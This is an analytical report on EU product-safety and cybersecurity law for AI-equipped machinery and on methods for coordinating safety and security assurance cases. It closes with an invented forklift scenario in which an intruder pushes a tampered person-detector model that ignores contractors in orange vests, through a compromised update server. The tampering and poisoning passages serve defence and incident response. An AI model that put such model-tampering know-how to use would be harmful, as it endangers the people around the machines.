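Suppose the maker retrains the camera to resist the lamp, and the new model misses bare hands slightly more often. Under the Cyber Resilience Act this is probably an ordinary security update, since the press has the same purpose and is harder to attack. Under the Machinery Regulation the increased risk of injury matters, but if the maker planned for retraining in its original risk assessment, the update does not meet the first condition for a substantial modification. The recitals say that this assessment should address foreseen software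 updates. Even an unplanned update is substantial only if the press now needs further protection, such as the old light beam wired back into the controller. A model that protects hands slightly less well could therefore reach presses already in use without a new assessment under either law. The maker would still have to act if it had reason to believe that those presses no longer conformed.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires each new press to have the available security patches when it goes on sale. If a notified body has certified the design, the maker needs that body's additional approval for changes that may affect conformity. Until the approval arrives, the maker may have no version it can lawfully sell, because the unpatched press has a known weakness and the patched one lacks a certificate.

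A rule in Article 43 of the AI Act would help with planned changes. If an AI system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial. But Article 43 is not among the articles that the Omnibus requires the Commission to reflect in machinery law.

Whoever makes a substantial modification must arrange the new assessment and, under the Machinery Regulation, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that retrains the camera on pictures of its own gloves could take on these duties. Linklaters reports that the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act let manufacturers reuse tests and documents for unchanged parts in the new assessment, provided they considered the effect of the change on the whole product. Such reuse saves much more work on the steel frame than on a retrained model.

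The threshold also affects old machines. Apart from the reporting duties, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. This gives an owner a reason to leave an old press as it is, even if a larger change would make it more secure.

### The missing standards

EU product laws set goals and leave most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from the European standards organisations and publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. If a maker follows one, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The maker may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

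In August 2026 EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. Late standards were also a main reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Omnibus lets machine makers rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once these are available, until the Machinery Regulation has its own.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that would let a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act and a product law together. According to the recitals, these joint standards are meant to build on the separate ones already published for each law, so they will probably arrive last. The recitals to the Cyber Resilience Act call for its standards and the machinery standards to treat the same risks consistently. If the standards organisations do not produce the standards requested, the Commission can write its own common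 specifications for machinery.

The legal duties apply even if the standards are not ready. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For example, a press maker could use the ISA/IEC 62443 series for security, but would have to explain why the series is sufficient for a camera that protects hands.

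### Separate laws or one

Separate laws can make duties clearer. The Cyber Resilience Act protects customers from stolen data and stopped production as well as from injury, and a machine safety law would have little reason to cover the first two. Its 24-hour deadline makes sense for a vulnerability that attackers are using on many machines at once, but would be excessive for a badly printed manual. The boundary between the laws is also fairly explicit. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves safety risks from security breaches to other laws, and the Machinery Regulation requires security measures only where safety is at stake.

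Specialist assessors are another advantage, because someone who can judge a set of training images may know nothing about hydraulic presses. The Omnibus introduces codes for different kinds of AI, such as systems that process images or text, so that authorities can limit each notified body to the kinds it is competent to assess. But these codes are for assessments under the AI Act, and the accompanying list of product types no longer includes machinery, so the press maker will depend on machinery assessors learning to assess AI.

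The most common objection is the cost of duplicated files. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from an industry lobby, estimates that ending double assessment would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The lobby has an interest in a high figure, and this one is a maximum. But about 98 per cent of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's recitals, so even a fraction of that amount would matter. Makers of medical devices such as infusion pumps still face overlapping duties.

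The larger safety problem is that none of the three laws expressly requires anyone to check that the arguments agree. The security file for the press might commit the manufacturer to patching any serious vulnerability within a week of its discovery. The argument in the machinery file might depend on the camera running the version the notified body examined, while the AI file gives the accuracy of a model from two updates ago. Each assessor could approve one file, and the press could still run a model that none of the files describes. A careful manufacturer would look for such conflicts, because it is responsible for compliance with every law it lists in the declaration, but it could complete all the required documents without doing so.

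Merging the laws would not be enough to prevent this, since three teams can contradict one another in a single file. The Omnibus makes it more likely that the safety and AI arguments will be compared, because the same notified body may eventually assess both the machine and its AI function. The security argument, which is likely to change most often, remains under a separate law.

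## Coordinating separate arguments: the Safety-Security Assurance Framework

The maker of the press needs a safety argument, a security argument and eventually an AI argument, and no law expressly requires anyone to compare them. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) proposed the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) to organise the comparison between safety and security. Each team keeps its own argument, but the teams agree in advance on synchronisation points, when they exchange results and check what each has assumed about the other. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), developed the proposal into a full method.

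### Why the teams stay apart

Safety engineers value openness, whereas security engineers may treat secrecy as a legitimate protection. A safety case has to explain how a system avoids harm, and Johnson and Kelly point out that this explanation gives an attacker "a clear blueprint of system weaknesses". Security teams also tend to be small and short of experienced people, so a method that needs a security specialist at every safety workshop may fail because nobody is free to attend. Safety and security work also move at different speeds, and several major security patches can come out before a joint analysis is finished.

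Safety and security teams that work completely separately can miss risks that arise between their designs. Suppose a firewall blocks unfamiliar messages, and one of them is an emergency "stop" command. Each team's design is sensible on its own, but the machine keeps running. Johnson calls this an interaction risk, one that starts in one discipline and takes effect in the other. If the teams first compare their work near the end of a project, they will find such risks when changes are expensive.

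IEC TR 63069, a technical report from the standards body IEC, covers using the main industrial safety and security standards together, and it shows how separate the two assessments can be. Vankeirsbilck explains in *Co-assuring Security and Safety during Software Development* that the safety assessment assumes that the security measures work, and the security assessment deals with the threats. This divides the work clearly, but the safety assessment depends on that assumption, so somebody has to tell the safety team when it fails.

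### Five steps

SSAF organises this exchange in five steps, which teams may repeat or overlap.

1. Both teams agree on shared goals, a vocabulary and the synchronisation points.
2. Each team maps its own process, including the information each task needs and the documents it produces.
3. Each team builds its own argument and connects those documents to the claims they support.
4. The teams link items in one argument to the items they affect in the other, and argue that each interaction risk is under control.
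5. When something changes, the teams update the links and the arguments.

The shared vocabulary can keep two definitions of the same word, as long as both teams know the difference. For an insulin pump, "likelihood" may mean a measured failure rate to the safety team and a judgement about attackers to the security team.

Johnson worked out what the safety and security teams might exchange in EULYNX, a European project to standardise railway interlockings, which prevent signals and points from setting up conflicting routes. Johnson added six synchronisation points to the project's safety process. At the first, the teams would agree on goals and terms before anyone wrote the safety plan. Later, the safety engineers would tell the security team which assets mattered most and what their loss could cause, and the security team would update the hazard records with its own findings. At the last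 point, the security team would supply evidence that its controls worked. The project's head of safety found the analysis informative but said security staff needed to take part.

The number and timing of these exchanges are hard to choose. If two teams meet every three months and new flaws appear at random, the safety team hears of a flaw, on average, more than six weeks after it appears. Requiring an immediate exchange whenever a flaw affects a linked claim would remove most of the delay, but only for effects that somebody has already linked. In *Rise of the Robots*, Johnson (2021) listed when to trigger synchronisation and when to stop analysing as questions that were still open.

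### From a radio flaw to a safety claim

An insulin pump can kill its user by delivering too much insulin. In Johnson's example, the safety argument includes the claim that the designers have adequately dealt with commands for excess insulin. The evidence for this claim is a fault tree in which one fault is a malicious command. The security team has an attack tree that shows how an attacker could issue such a command and the countermeasures against this, such as restricting physical access to the pump's wired connection. In step 4, the teams link the malicious command in the attack tree to the same event in the fault tree.

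In October 2016, security researchers disclosed three vulnerabilities in a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. It exchanged unencrypted radio messages with its remote control, and the pairing between the two was weak enough for a stranger to impersonate the remote. The pump also had no defence against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. With the link in place, the teams could trace the weak pairing through both arguments:

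- A stranger can impersonate the remote control.
- The stranger can therefore send the pump a malicious command.
- The pump can therefore deliver more insulin than the user intended.
- The fault tree therefore no longer supports the claim about excess insulin.

Restricting access to the wired connection does not help, because the new route is wireless. With the trace, the safety engineer can see which claim has lost its support without understanding radio pairing, and the security engineer can see why the flaw is urgent without knowing how insulin works. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to recall the pump, disable the remote control or accept the risk for a time.

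Johnson reconstructed this trace after the disclosure, so it illustrates the method but does not prove that a manufacturer would have drawn the link beforehand. In a second exercise, Johnson tested whether linking could reveal something new. He took a published list of hazards for infusion pumps and a separate list of threats, and matched entries that shared a property, such as how the device recovers from failure. The matches produced three interaction risks that were missing from the guidance that listed the threats. In one, malware prevents staff from retrieving patient records. The hazard list graded this loss of data as moderate, but Johnson argued that it could be major because staff often cannot treat a patient without the patient's history.

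The exercise also showed that the work can grow quickly, since a single threat matched five hazards. If a larger product had 40 threats with five matches each, the teams would have 200 links to examine. At 15 minutes per link, that would take 50 hours of joint meetings. Johnson suggests starting with the links that lead to the most severe harm.

### Gaps in the organisation

A link between two diagrams is unreliable if the person who drew it misunderstood the system. SSAF therefore includes a second argument that gives reasons to trust the first. Johnson groups the possible weaknesses under concepts, structure, people, process and tools, and supplies more than 100 claims that teams can check, with questions to prompt them.

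For the blocked "stop" command, the technical argument might rest on an analysis of every situation in which the message could fail to arrive. The supporting argument would include the claim that the analysts knew enough about the network. If the company's hiring policy kept it from employing anyone with that knowledge, nobody can support that claim, however thorough the analysis looks. A manager would have to fix this, and may never have seen the diagram of either argument.

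Johnson used these headings to compare two sets of principles from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, one for assessing safety and one for assessing security. The two sets overlapped on culture, competence and governance, but had little or nothing in common on trade-offs, communication or synchronisation. The safety principles included a statement that safety and security measures should not compromise each other, but the security principles had no equivalent.

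At a workshop, 12 ONR inspectors said that a safety case usually had a clear owner, but the person who carried out a security plan was often not the person who had written it. If a security failure injured someone, it might be unclear who was accountable. SSAF can reveal this problem, but Johnson left open how to assign responsibility and how to decide between conflicting requirements.

### The IET code and the 2025 guidance

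The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, publishes a code of practice on cyber security and safety with 15 shared principles. The first makes the board accountable for both safety and security, and others cover competence, suppliers and risk management. Under principle 11, safety and security assessments should inform each other and lead to a coherent solution. According to Vankeirsbilck, the code treats it as a good sign if hazard study results reach the security analysts, and a bad sign if the safety analysis ignores malicious action.

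Vankeirsbilck considers the code a useful starting point but very high-level. Commenters on the draft had similar concerns. Johnson analysed 611 comments from the public review and found that trade-offs were among the most frequent topics. Several commenters wanted more guidance on where trade-offs occur, and some questioned whether safety should always take precedence.

In March 2025 a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, published *Through-Life Co-Assurance of System Safety & Cyber Security*. The group had found little guidance on how to structure an argument covering both subjects. The document extends the technical principles of the IET code and uses SSAF to develop a co-assurance case, which an organisation can use to argue that it has coordinated the two disciplines for a particular system.

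In Johnson's version of such a case, the top claim is that the teams manage the interaction risks acceptably. The next level has one claim for each interaction risk, followed by the requirements that control that risk. The links between the two analyses serve as evidence. The co-assurance case refers to the safety case and the security case, which remain separate documents. Johnson's example for the insulin pump is a claim that the designers have mitigated every identified attack that leads to dangerously low blood sugar.

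This structure can make a principle easier to check. A company might say that it follows principle 11 because its safety and security managers meet every month. A co-assurance case for the pump would need a more specific claim, such as that the fault tree includes every route to a malicious command shown in the current attack tree. A reviewer could compare the two trees and find any missing routes.

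The harder parts of the guidance are unfinished. According to SCSC's 2025 web page *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, the group was still developing advice on evaluating risk where safety and security meet, including trade-offs. It had paused its work on mapping the two vocabularies, although SSAF needs an agreed vocabulary from the first step.

### Three alternatives

Supporters of **one merged argument** point to what safety and security have in common. In both, engineers identify what could go wrong, choose measures against it and collect evidence that the measures work. Making two arguments about the same product repeats some of this work, and the arguments may contradict each other. In 2005 Lautieri, Cooper and Jackson based a method called SafSec on these similarities. In *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors*, Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues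 make a related case for a single model, arguing that separate analyses rarely capture interactions, such as a strong login procedure that delays an urgent safety action.

Another option is **a safety case that includes security claims**, as in the 2013 device case. Its supporters argue that many industries already require a safety case, and that it should cover any attack that could make a safety claim false. Engineers can also introduce the approach gradually. Guidance from the University of York suggests that innovative projects without fully defined processes apply parts of PAS 11281, the road code of practice, and gather experience in building security-informed safety cases.

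**System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)**, developed by Nancy Leveson, is based on the idea that accidents are failures to control a system, which can happen even if no component breaks. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, commands and feedback. For each command, they consider whether a hazard could result from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for too long or too short a period. Finally, they look for reasons these hazardous cases might occur.

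For the insulin pump, "deliver insulin" is an unsafe command when the user's blood sugar is already low. A faulty sensor, a mistaken user or a forged message could cause it. Young and Leveson extended the method in 2013 as STPA-Sec, which adds deliberate causes. They argue that security analysts should start from the losses the system must avoid, because nobody can predict every attacker. The pump must not deliver insulin at low blood sugar, whoever or whatever sends the command. Howard (2019), in *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*, developed another variant, SE-STPA, to correct security shortfalls Howard saw in Leveson's approach, and refined it in two case studies.

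The table compares the four approaches on five practical problems.

| | Separate arguments (SSAF) | One merged argument | Safety case with security claims | STPA and STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Teams use their own methods, but a few people must understand both | Authors and reviewers need both kinds | Safety engineers lead and need security specialists for some claims | Both teams must learn to model control |
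| Duplicated work | Most, because of two arguments and the links | Least | Little, but security issues unrelated to safety need their own case | Little in the analysis, but someone still has to write the case |
| Conflicting requirements | Appear at synchronisation points | Appear in one document | Appear only if they affect safety | Appear if the model includes the security controls |
| Different rates of change | Each argument can change separately | A security change may reopen the whole argument | A security change may reopen safety claims | The control model may last, but attack scenarios need revision |
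| Confidential details | Security team can share a conclusion without the details | Every reader may see them | Safety assessors may see them | Everyone working on the model may see them |

SSAF's advantages are clearest in the last two rows. The security team can tell the safety team that a stranger within radio range can command the pump, without explaining how, and this is enough for the safety team to withdraw a claim. If the security team later says that the route is closed, the safety team will find that harder to accept without seeing the evidence. An assessor with permission to see both arguments could check the evidence for them.

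A merged argument makes more sense for a small product with one team, since synchronising separate arguments would only add paperwork. It also makes conflicts harder to miss. For a large system with frequent patches, I expect a merged argument to go out of date faster than separate ones.

 

STPA is a way of finding problems, not of arguing that engineers have solved them, so it is less of a rival to the other three than it appears in the table. A safety team could use it inside SSAF. Johnson and Kelly cite an automotive study in which STPA-Sec worked best at the concept stage but was not sufficient on its own.

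None of the four approaches resolves a conflict once people have found it. Suppose the pump's designers require the user to confirm every remote dose on the pump itself. This stops forged commands but makes the remote control nearly useless to someone who wears the pump under clothing. Somebody with authority over both requirements has to choose between them and record the reason.

### Attacks as defeaters

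People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they may collect supporting evidence and overlook reasons for doubt. Assurance 2.0, an approach that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020, is meant to counter this tendency. Writers must make each claim follow from its subclaims and state any further assumptions. They also search for reasons to doubt the argument, called defeaters, and record them in the case. They can answer a defeater by showing that it is false, changing the design or the argument, or justifying the remaining risk as acceptable. The goal is to leave no credible doubt that would change the decision to use the system.

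An attack fits this format well. Imagine a later insulin pump in which a trained model reads a glucose sensor and chooses the dose. The case contains the claim that the model chooses a safe dose for the user's current condition, and the evidence is a set of tests on recorded patient data. An attacker could defeat different parts of this argument:

- "Someone can replay yesterday's sensor readings" challenges the claim itself, because the model would choose a dose for yesterday's condition.
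- "Someone altered the patient data used in the tests" challenges the evidence.
- "The tests included only genuine readings" challenges the step from the test results to safety in use, where readings may be false.

The designers might answer the replay defeater by adding a sequence number and an authentication code to each reading. The case then needs a new security claim that only the user's sensor holds the authentication key. That claim has its own defeaters, such as the possibility that the manufacturer used the same key in every sensor. The AI specialists could not have answered the replay defeater by making the model more accurate, because the model would be responding correctly to the readings it received.

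An attacker may also cause harm without intending to. Johnson describes someone who wants to copy a manufacturer's model and learns how it behaves by sending it many inputs. If the attacker does this to a working pump through the replay flaw, the pump may deliver too much insulin. A security team that classifies the attack as theft of intellectual property might not report it to the safety team. Recording the attack as a defeater of the dosing claim makes its connection to safety explicit.

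In Assurance 2.0, a defeater records what a security finding means for a safety or AI claim, while a synchronisation point in SSAF makes someone responsible for passing the finding on. Adding an AI team to the safety and security teams makes three pairs of teams instead of one, so there are more places where a finding can get lost.

### What a complete-looking argument can miss

The example claim for the insulin pump covers every *identified* attack. A company could link all of these to hazards, answer every recorded defeater and still be successfully attacked by a route nobody had thought of. A case that looks thorough might even increase this risk by persuading reviewers to stop searching. Johnson accepts much of this objection, acknowledging that teams cannot model a completely unknown interaction and that misuse of the framework could create a false sense of security.

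Johnson replies that an explicit argument is easier to attack and to repair. An independent reviewer can see which routes the authors considered and look for others. When someone discovers a new one, the links show which safety claims it affects. This is a good reason to write the argument down, but doing so helps mainly after someone has discovered the new route.

Assurance 2.0 adds a test of how much a piece of evidence is worth. Authors compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of testers tries to break into the pump and finds nothing. This would happen 95 per cent of the time if the pump had no serious weakness and 60 per cent of the time if it had one. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the pump has no serious weakness rises only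 to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61 per cent.

With better testers, who would miss a serious weakness only 10 per cent of the time, it rises to about 90 per cent. A box marked "penetration test passed" does not show how good the testers were. The figures also depend on the attacker's skill, because a more capable attacker may be able to exploit a weakness that the testers could not.

A hard limit, like the relief valve on the pressure vessel, reduces the need for a complete list of attacks that could cause the most severe harms. If a separate circuit capped the insulin delivered in an hour, reviewers would only need a complete list of ways to defeat the cap, which would be much shorter.

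### Evidence that coordination works

Most of the evidence for SSAF comes from small exercises by its inventor. Independent researchers carried out two others. One, on an infusion pump with an autonomous function, produced four attack paths that could lead to incorrect treatment, including one that began with altered training data. The other covered only security and linked decoys for catching intruders to principles from security standards. Johnson had trained the researchers in the method, so the exercises show that other people can learn it but not that they would succeed without help. The ONR inspectors were mostly positive about SSAF. They valued regular "touch points" between the teams, but warned that the method could burden small projects and depended on the communication skills of the people using it.

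Johnson also rated SSAF and seven other approaches on five capabilities, and only SSAF received full marks in all five. Johnson chose the capabilities and gave the ratings, and acknowledged the risk of bias. Johnson therefore made only a small claim of improved robustness based on this comparison.

*Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), published in November by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), reports on a British defence project's prototype tool, which combines security, safety and human factors, the study of how people work with a system. Instead of using SSAF, the tool's builders extended CAIRIS, an existing open-source program, and used STPA for the safety analysis, so the project was closer to a single shared model than to a set of coordinated arguments.

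Dstl gave the builders a case study about Pandora, a planned drone system for delivering ammunition, batteries and medicine to troops. They had to write user requirements for one small part, a plug-in that tracks deliveries on a mobile device. They spent about a week and produced 10 key user requirements, 16 user requirements, 23 human factors and safety requirements and 8 security requirements. Supporting analyses covered 7 tasks, 9 risks and 7 failures.

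Dstl had written down in advance what the requirements should consider, and checked how much of it they covered.

| Area | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Organisation | 100% |
| Equipment | 69% |
| Information | 56% |
| Training | 50% |
| Personnel | 50% |
| Logistics | 50% |
| Concepts and doctrine | 0% |

An eighth area, infrastructure, did not apply. Dstl thought more access to defence expertise, better time management and better quality checks could have increased coverage significantly. The percentages measure whether the team addressed the expected subjects, not whether the plug-in would be safe or secure.

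One requirement was for the drone to detect GPS spoofing, in which an attacker sends false satellite signals to mislead it about its position. The requirement was sensible but outside the project's scope, because the team was specifying only the tracking plug-in. But the plug-in might display a false position if the drone reported one, so the problem mattered to its users. Dstl recommends passing such requirements and the supporting analysis to whoever is responsible for the wider system. Synchronisation points within one project would not be enough, because the people who need the information work on another project.

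The shared tool did not keep all the information consistent either. An engineer who worked elsewhere and could not use it added contributions directly to the requirements document, where some failures had different names from those in the model. Security and human factors experts also sometimes disagreed about what "risk" meant. Both problems support Johnson's advice to agree on terms and exchanges at the start, and show that teams still need to do this when they share a model.

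Thron and colleagues, who built the tool, report that some security controls would have increased people's workload during urgent tasks, and that some such findings would not have been evident without the safety and human factors analyses. No second team worked without those analyses, so we don't know how many of the findings an experienced security team would have made anyway. The paper is not independent of Dstl's evaluation, because one of its authors, Shamal Faily, works at Dstl and has written a book about CAIRIS.

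Neither the SSAF exercises nor the defence project compared different ways of joining the arguments under similar conditions. Johnson describes a possible trial in which one team uses SSAF and another uses a different approach, but could not run it within a doctoral project. A useful trial would give both teams the same product, then disclose a new vulnerability and measure how long each took to find every safety claim it affected. It would also count the hours each team spent on coordination and the interactions it missed. Until someone runs such a trial, the choice between the four approaches rests mainly on reasoning about how teams work.

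## A worked example: a driverless forklift truck before and after a compromise

A warehouse runs 20 driverless forklift trucks among people on foot. The warehouse, its trucks and the figures about them are invented, but the response to the attack draws on published guidance.

Each truck has a camera and a trained model, the person detector, which stops the truck when someone is in its path. A separate laser scanner cuts the drive power when anything comes too close. The scanner contains no trained model and does not depend on the truck's main computer. Real machines have similar designs. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes a robot that carries parts around a car factory, with laser scanner fields as a backup. The construction-site forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) has standstill as its safe state, and after an emergency stop it stays still until an operator tells it to resume.

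### The case before the attack

The top claim is that the trucks are acceptably safe for people on foot in this warehouse. The owner accepts at most one dangerous event in 100 years across the fleet. A dangerous event occurs when a truck keeps moving towards a person because neither the detector nor the scanner has stopped it. Many people would step aside in time, so injuries would be rarer.

The safety argument is that two separate protections must fail before a truck endangers anyone. The detector misses 1 person in 10,000, the scanner fails 1 time in 1,000, and a stationary truck is harmless.

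The security argument is that nobody can change either protection without permission. The trucks accept a new model only if it carries a valid signature from the update server. The scanner has no network connection, and a technician needs a physical key to change its settings.

The AI argument is that the detector performs as well as the safety argument requires. The developers tested it on 30,000 randomly chosen encounters in the warehouse, and it missed nobody. A detector that missed more than 1 person in 10,000 would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

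Parts of this case have published precedents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of an emergency brake that protects pedestrians. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) contains an example case for a hypothetical robot in a storage pond for nuclear material. The example concentrates on collisions and gives two ways to reduce the risk.

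Each of the three arguments for the trucks depends on the other two.

| Argument | What it assumes | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | AI team |
| Safety | Nobody can reach the scanner from the update network | Security team |
| AI | The model weights and settings on every truck are the ones the developers tested | Security team |
| AI | The trucks keep to the aisles, speeds and lighting of the test | Safety team |
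| Security | Every model update triggers retesting before release | AI team |
| Security | Staff can stop the whole fleet at any time without endangering anyone | Safety team |

The teams would check these assumptions at their synchronisation points, and a claim that any one of them is false is a defeater. The last row looks the safest, because a stationary truck already counts as harmless in the safety argument.

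### The calculation

A person is in a truck's path 50,000 times a year, or about 137 times a day across the fleet. If the two protections fail independently, the expected number of dangerous events is

50,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.005 a year,

or one in 200 years, which meets the owner's target. Now suppose an attacker installs an altered model that ignores people in 2 per cent of encounters, disables the scanners, or does both.

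| Detector | Scanner | Dangerous events a year |
|---|---|---|
| As tested | Working | 0.005 |
| Altered | Working | 1 |
| As tested | Disabled | 5 |
| Altered | Disabled | 1,000 |

Disabling the scanners does more harm than altering the detector. Altering the detector makes it miss 200 times as many people. A working scanner catches 999 of every 1,000 people the detector misses, so disabling the scanners increases the number of undetected people by a factor of 1,000. The security team should therefore protect the scanners first, even though the detector's trained model is newer and probably attracts more attention.

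The original figure could be far too low even without an attacker. The tested detector misses about five people a year. If one in 100 of those misses had a cause that also made the scanner miss the person, such as a pallet hiding them until the last moment, this would add 0.05 dangerous events a year. That is ten times the calculated figure and five times the owner's limit.

### Noticing the attack

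On Monday morning an intruder logs in to the update server with a stolen password and sends an altered detector to all 20 trucks. The altered detector fails to detect anyone in the orange vest worn by visiting contractors, who account for 2 per cent of encounters. The trucks accept the detector file because the intruder used the server to sign it. The signature shows that the file came from the server, but not that anyone tested it.

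The scanners still work, and their records offer the best chance of noticing the change. A scanner has to stop a truck for a person about five times a year with the tested model and nearly three times a day with the altered one. The warehouse could investigate whenever this happens three times in one day. If misses occurred at random, the tested model would trigger this rule about once in 6,500 years, while the altered model would have about an even chance of triggering it on the first day. A dirty camera could also trigger the rule, but that would need investigating too.

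Staff still have to consider an attack as a possible cause. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes three simulated attacks on a small laboratory production line with a robot and a conveyor. In one, while the factory was unstaffed, an intruder used a stolen password to change which product the conveyor was set to make. The machine rejected the parts that the operator had loaded, dropping them on the floor. In the scenario, managers blamed the operator and gave him a written warning after the second day. An engineer called the security team on the fourth day, and an alarm revealed the intruder's connection on the fifth.

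That intruder changed no program and used a setting that the conveyor's software allowed, so a check of the program file would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, an attacker could raise the confidence the detector needs before it reports a person, without changing its weights. This is why the assumption in the table covers settings as well as weights.

If the intruder had also disabled the scanners, they would have recorded no stops. Nobody would find that strange, because about ten weeks normally pass between stops for a person. The warehouse therefore needs to test the scanners directly. Each morning, staff could place a post in front of every truck and measure the distance at which the scanner reacts. A disabled scanner could then go unnoticed for at most a day, although almost three dangerous events would still occur in that day with the altered detector.

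### Which claims to suspend

The third scanner stop comes on Tuesday. An engineer calculates the cryptographic fingerprint of the model on one truck and finds that it differs from the fingerprint in the developers' test report. The claim that this truck runs the tested model is false. The claim is unproven for the other 19 trucks, but since they all take updates from the same server, the team should treat it as false for them too.

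The other suspensions follow from the table of assumptions. Without the tested weights, the 30,000 encounters no longer support the miss rate, so the figure of 0.005 and the top claim lose their support too. The team also has to suspend the claim that only tested models receive a signature, because the intruder has obtained one for an untested model.

The claim about the scanners is harder to judge. Nobody has found anything wrong with them, but the evidence that they have no network connection is a wiring inspection from two years ago, and somebody may have added a connection since. A technician can inspect the trucks again in a few hours. If the scanners work, the altered model causes about 0.003 dangerous events a day. A 1 per cent chance that the intruder has disabled them all would add about 0.03 a day, ten times as much. The decision to stop the fleet therefore depends mainly on the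 scanners, although the only confirmed damage is to the detector.

### Who may stop the fleet

In the scenarios Powell and colleagues describe, the factory's response plan sets out in advance who has authority. It allows the operator to shut down the affected equipment after certain kinds of attack. The operations manager takes command and oversees the IT manager, who leads the technical work. A safety officer also joins the team.

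The warehouse could use similar rules. Anyone on the floor may stop a single truck, and the shift supervisor may stop the whole fleet without waiting for proof of an attack. The trucks should restart only if the operations manager decides to restart them and all three assurance teams agree. An unnecessary stop normally interrupts work for an hour or two, whereas a premature restart could put trucks running the altered model back among people.

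If the supervisor disconnected the trucks from the network and kept them running, this would keep out further commands, but the detector would be as dangerous as before because the altered model is already on the trucks. Isolation worked in the conveyor scenario because the intruder needed the connection to change the setting again. The team there decided that a shutdown was unnecessary and kept the isolated machines running under local control.

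### Whether stopping is safe

The supervisor presses the fleet stop, and 20 trucks halt wherever they are. One has a pallet raised six metres above an aisle, and another is blocking a fire exit.

The safety argument considered one truck at a time, and the risk of a single truck stopping in a dangerous place looked small. Suppose each truck spends 5 per cent of its working time in places where a long stop would endanger someone. The chance that at least one of 20 trucks is in such a place is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, so the assumption in the last row of the table is more likely than not to fail when somebody relies on it. Bloomfield and colleagues raised the same problem when they noted that a junction could be a hazardous place for their golf cart to stop.

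Alternatively, each truck could lower its load, drive to a parking bay and stop there. This works well for an ordinary fault, but after an attack the intruder may control the software that drives the truck. Cutting the drive power is safer if the circuit that does so is separate from that software. People then have to move the badly placed trucks by hand, starting with the one at the fire exit. The plan should list the places where a stopped truck would cause a problem, so that nobody has to search for them during an emergency.

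Staff may have lost the skills needed to move the trucks. CISA and its partner agencies warn in their guidance on AI in industrial systems that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and they recommend training people to respond when the AI's outputs are invalid. A driver who has not operated a forklift for a year is also a hazard, so the warehouse should include manual driving in its regular drills.

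Powell and colleagues use "shut down" to mean that the machinery is in a safe state while all the computing equipment stays on. Investigators can then copy the contents of the computers as evidence before anyone changes them. On a battery-powered truck, they have limited time to do this.

The team also has to check that its countermeasures are safe. In one of the NIST scenarios, the safety officer considers the plan to isolate and scan the affected computers before the team carries it out. Powell and colleagues also warn that a security product designed for offices could accidentally block a safety function. In the warehouse, disconnecting the server that keeps trucks apart would be dangerous unless they had all stopped.

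### Restoring a trusted model

The team now needs a copy of the detector from before the attack. OT Security Notes' *Recovery Procedures* (2026), a set of lecture notes on industrial security, recommends checking when each backup was made relative to the first compromise, and whether anyone has opened or changed it since. Suppose the server's records show that the intruder first logged in three weeks before Monday. Last week's backup may contain an altered detector even if the trucks were still running the correct one at the time.

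The fingerprint in the test report can settle this, provided the intruder could not change the report. If the report and the backup are on the same server, an intruder can replace both and they will still match. NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026) recommends storing fingerprints of backup files and comparing them before restoration, and suggests storage media that nobody can overwrite. It also recommends keeping both paper and electronic copies of engineering documents. An intruder on the server could not change the fingerprint in a printed test report.

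A matching fingerprint, like a valid signature, would not reveal that someone had poisoned the training pictures before the test, so the team has to find out how far the intrusion extended. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, includes a sample procedure for detecting poisoned training data. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* recommends that organisations make an inventory of their AI assets before any incident. Without one, the warehouse may not even know which company holds the pictures.

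Some owners have no old version to restore. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update outside the owner's control. An owner of such an application cannot assume that the approved version stays in use. If the detector ran on a supplier's computers, the warehouse would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep every version it had tested.

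The intruder may have changed more than the model. In the conveyor scenario, the team reset the controller to its factory state, reinstalled the program from protected storage and compared checksums. It also moved the engineering software to a new computer while investigators kept the old one. The warehouse should likewise rebuild the update server, replace the signing key and close the route by which the intruder entered. Otherwise the intruder could install the altered model again.

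### Why the old test results stopped counting

The developers' test is still a true record of what one model did in 30,000 encounters. It is evidence about the trucks only if somebody also shows that the trucks run that model. After Monday's attack they no longer did, although nobody knew until Tuesday. Adelard gives the general rule that test results apply only to the version tested.

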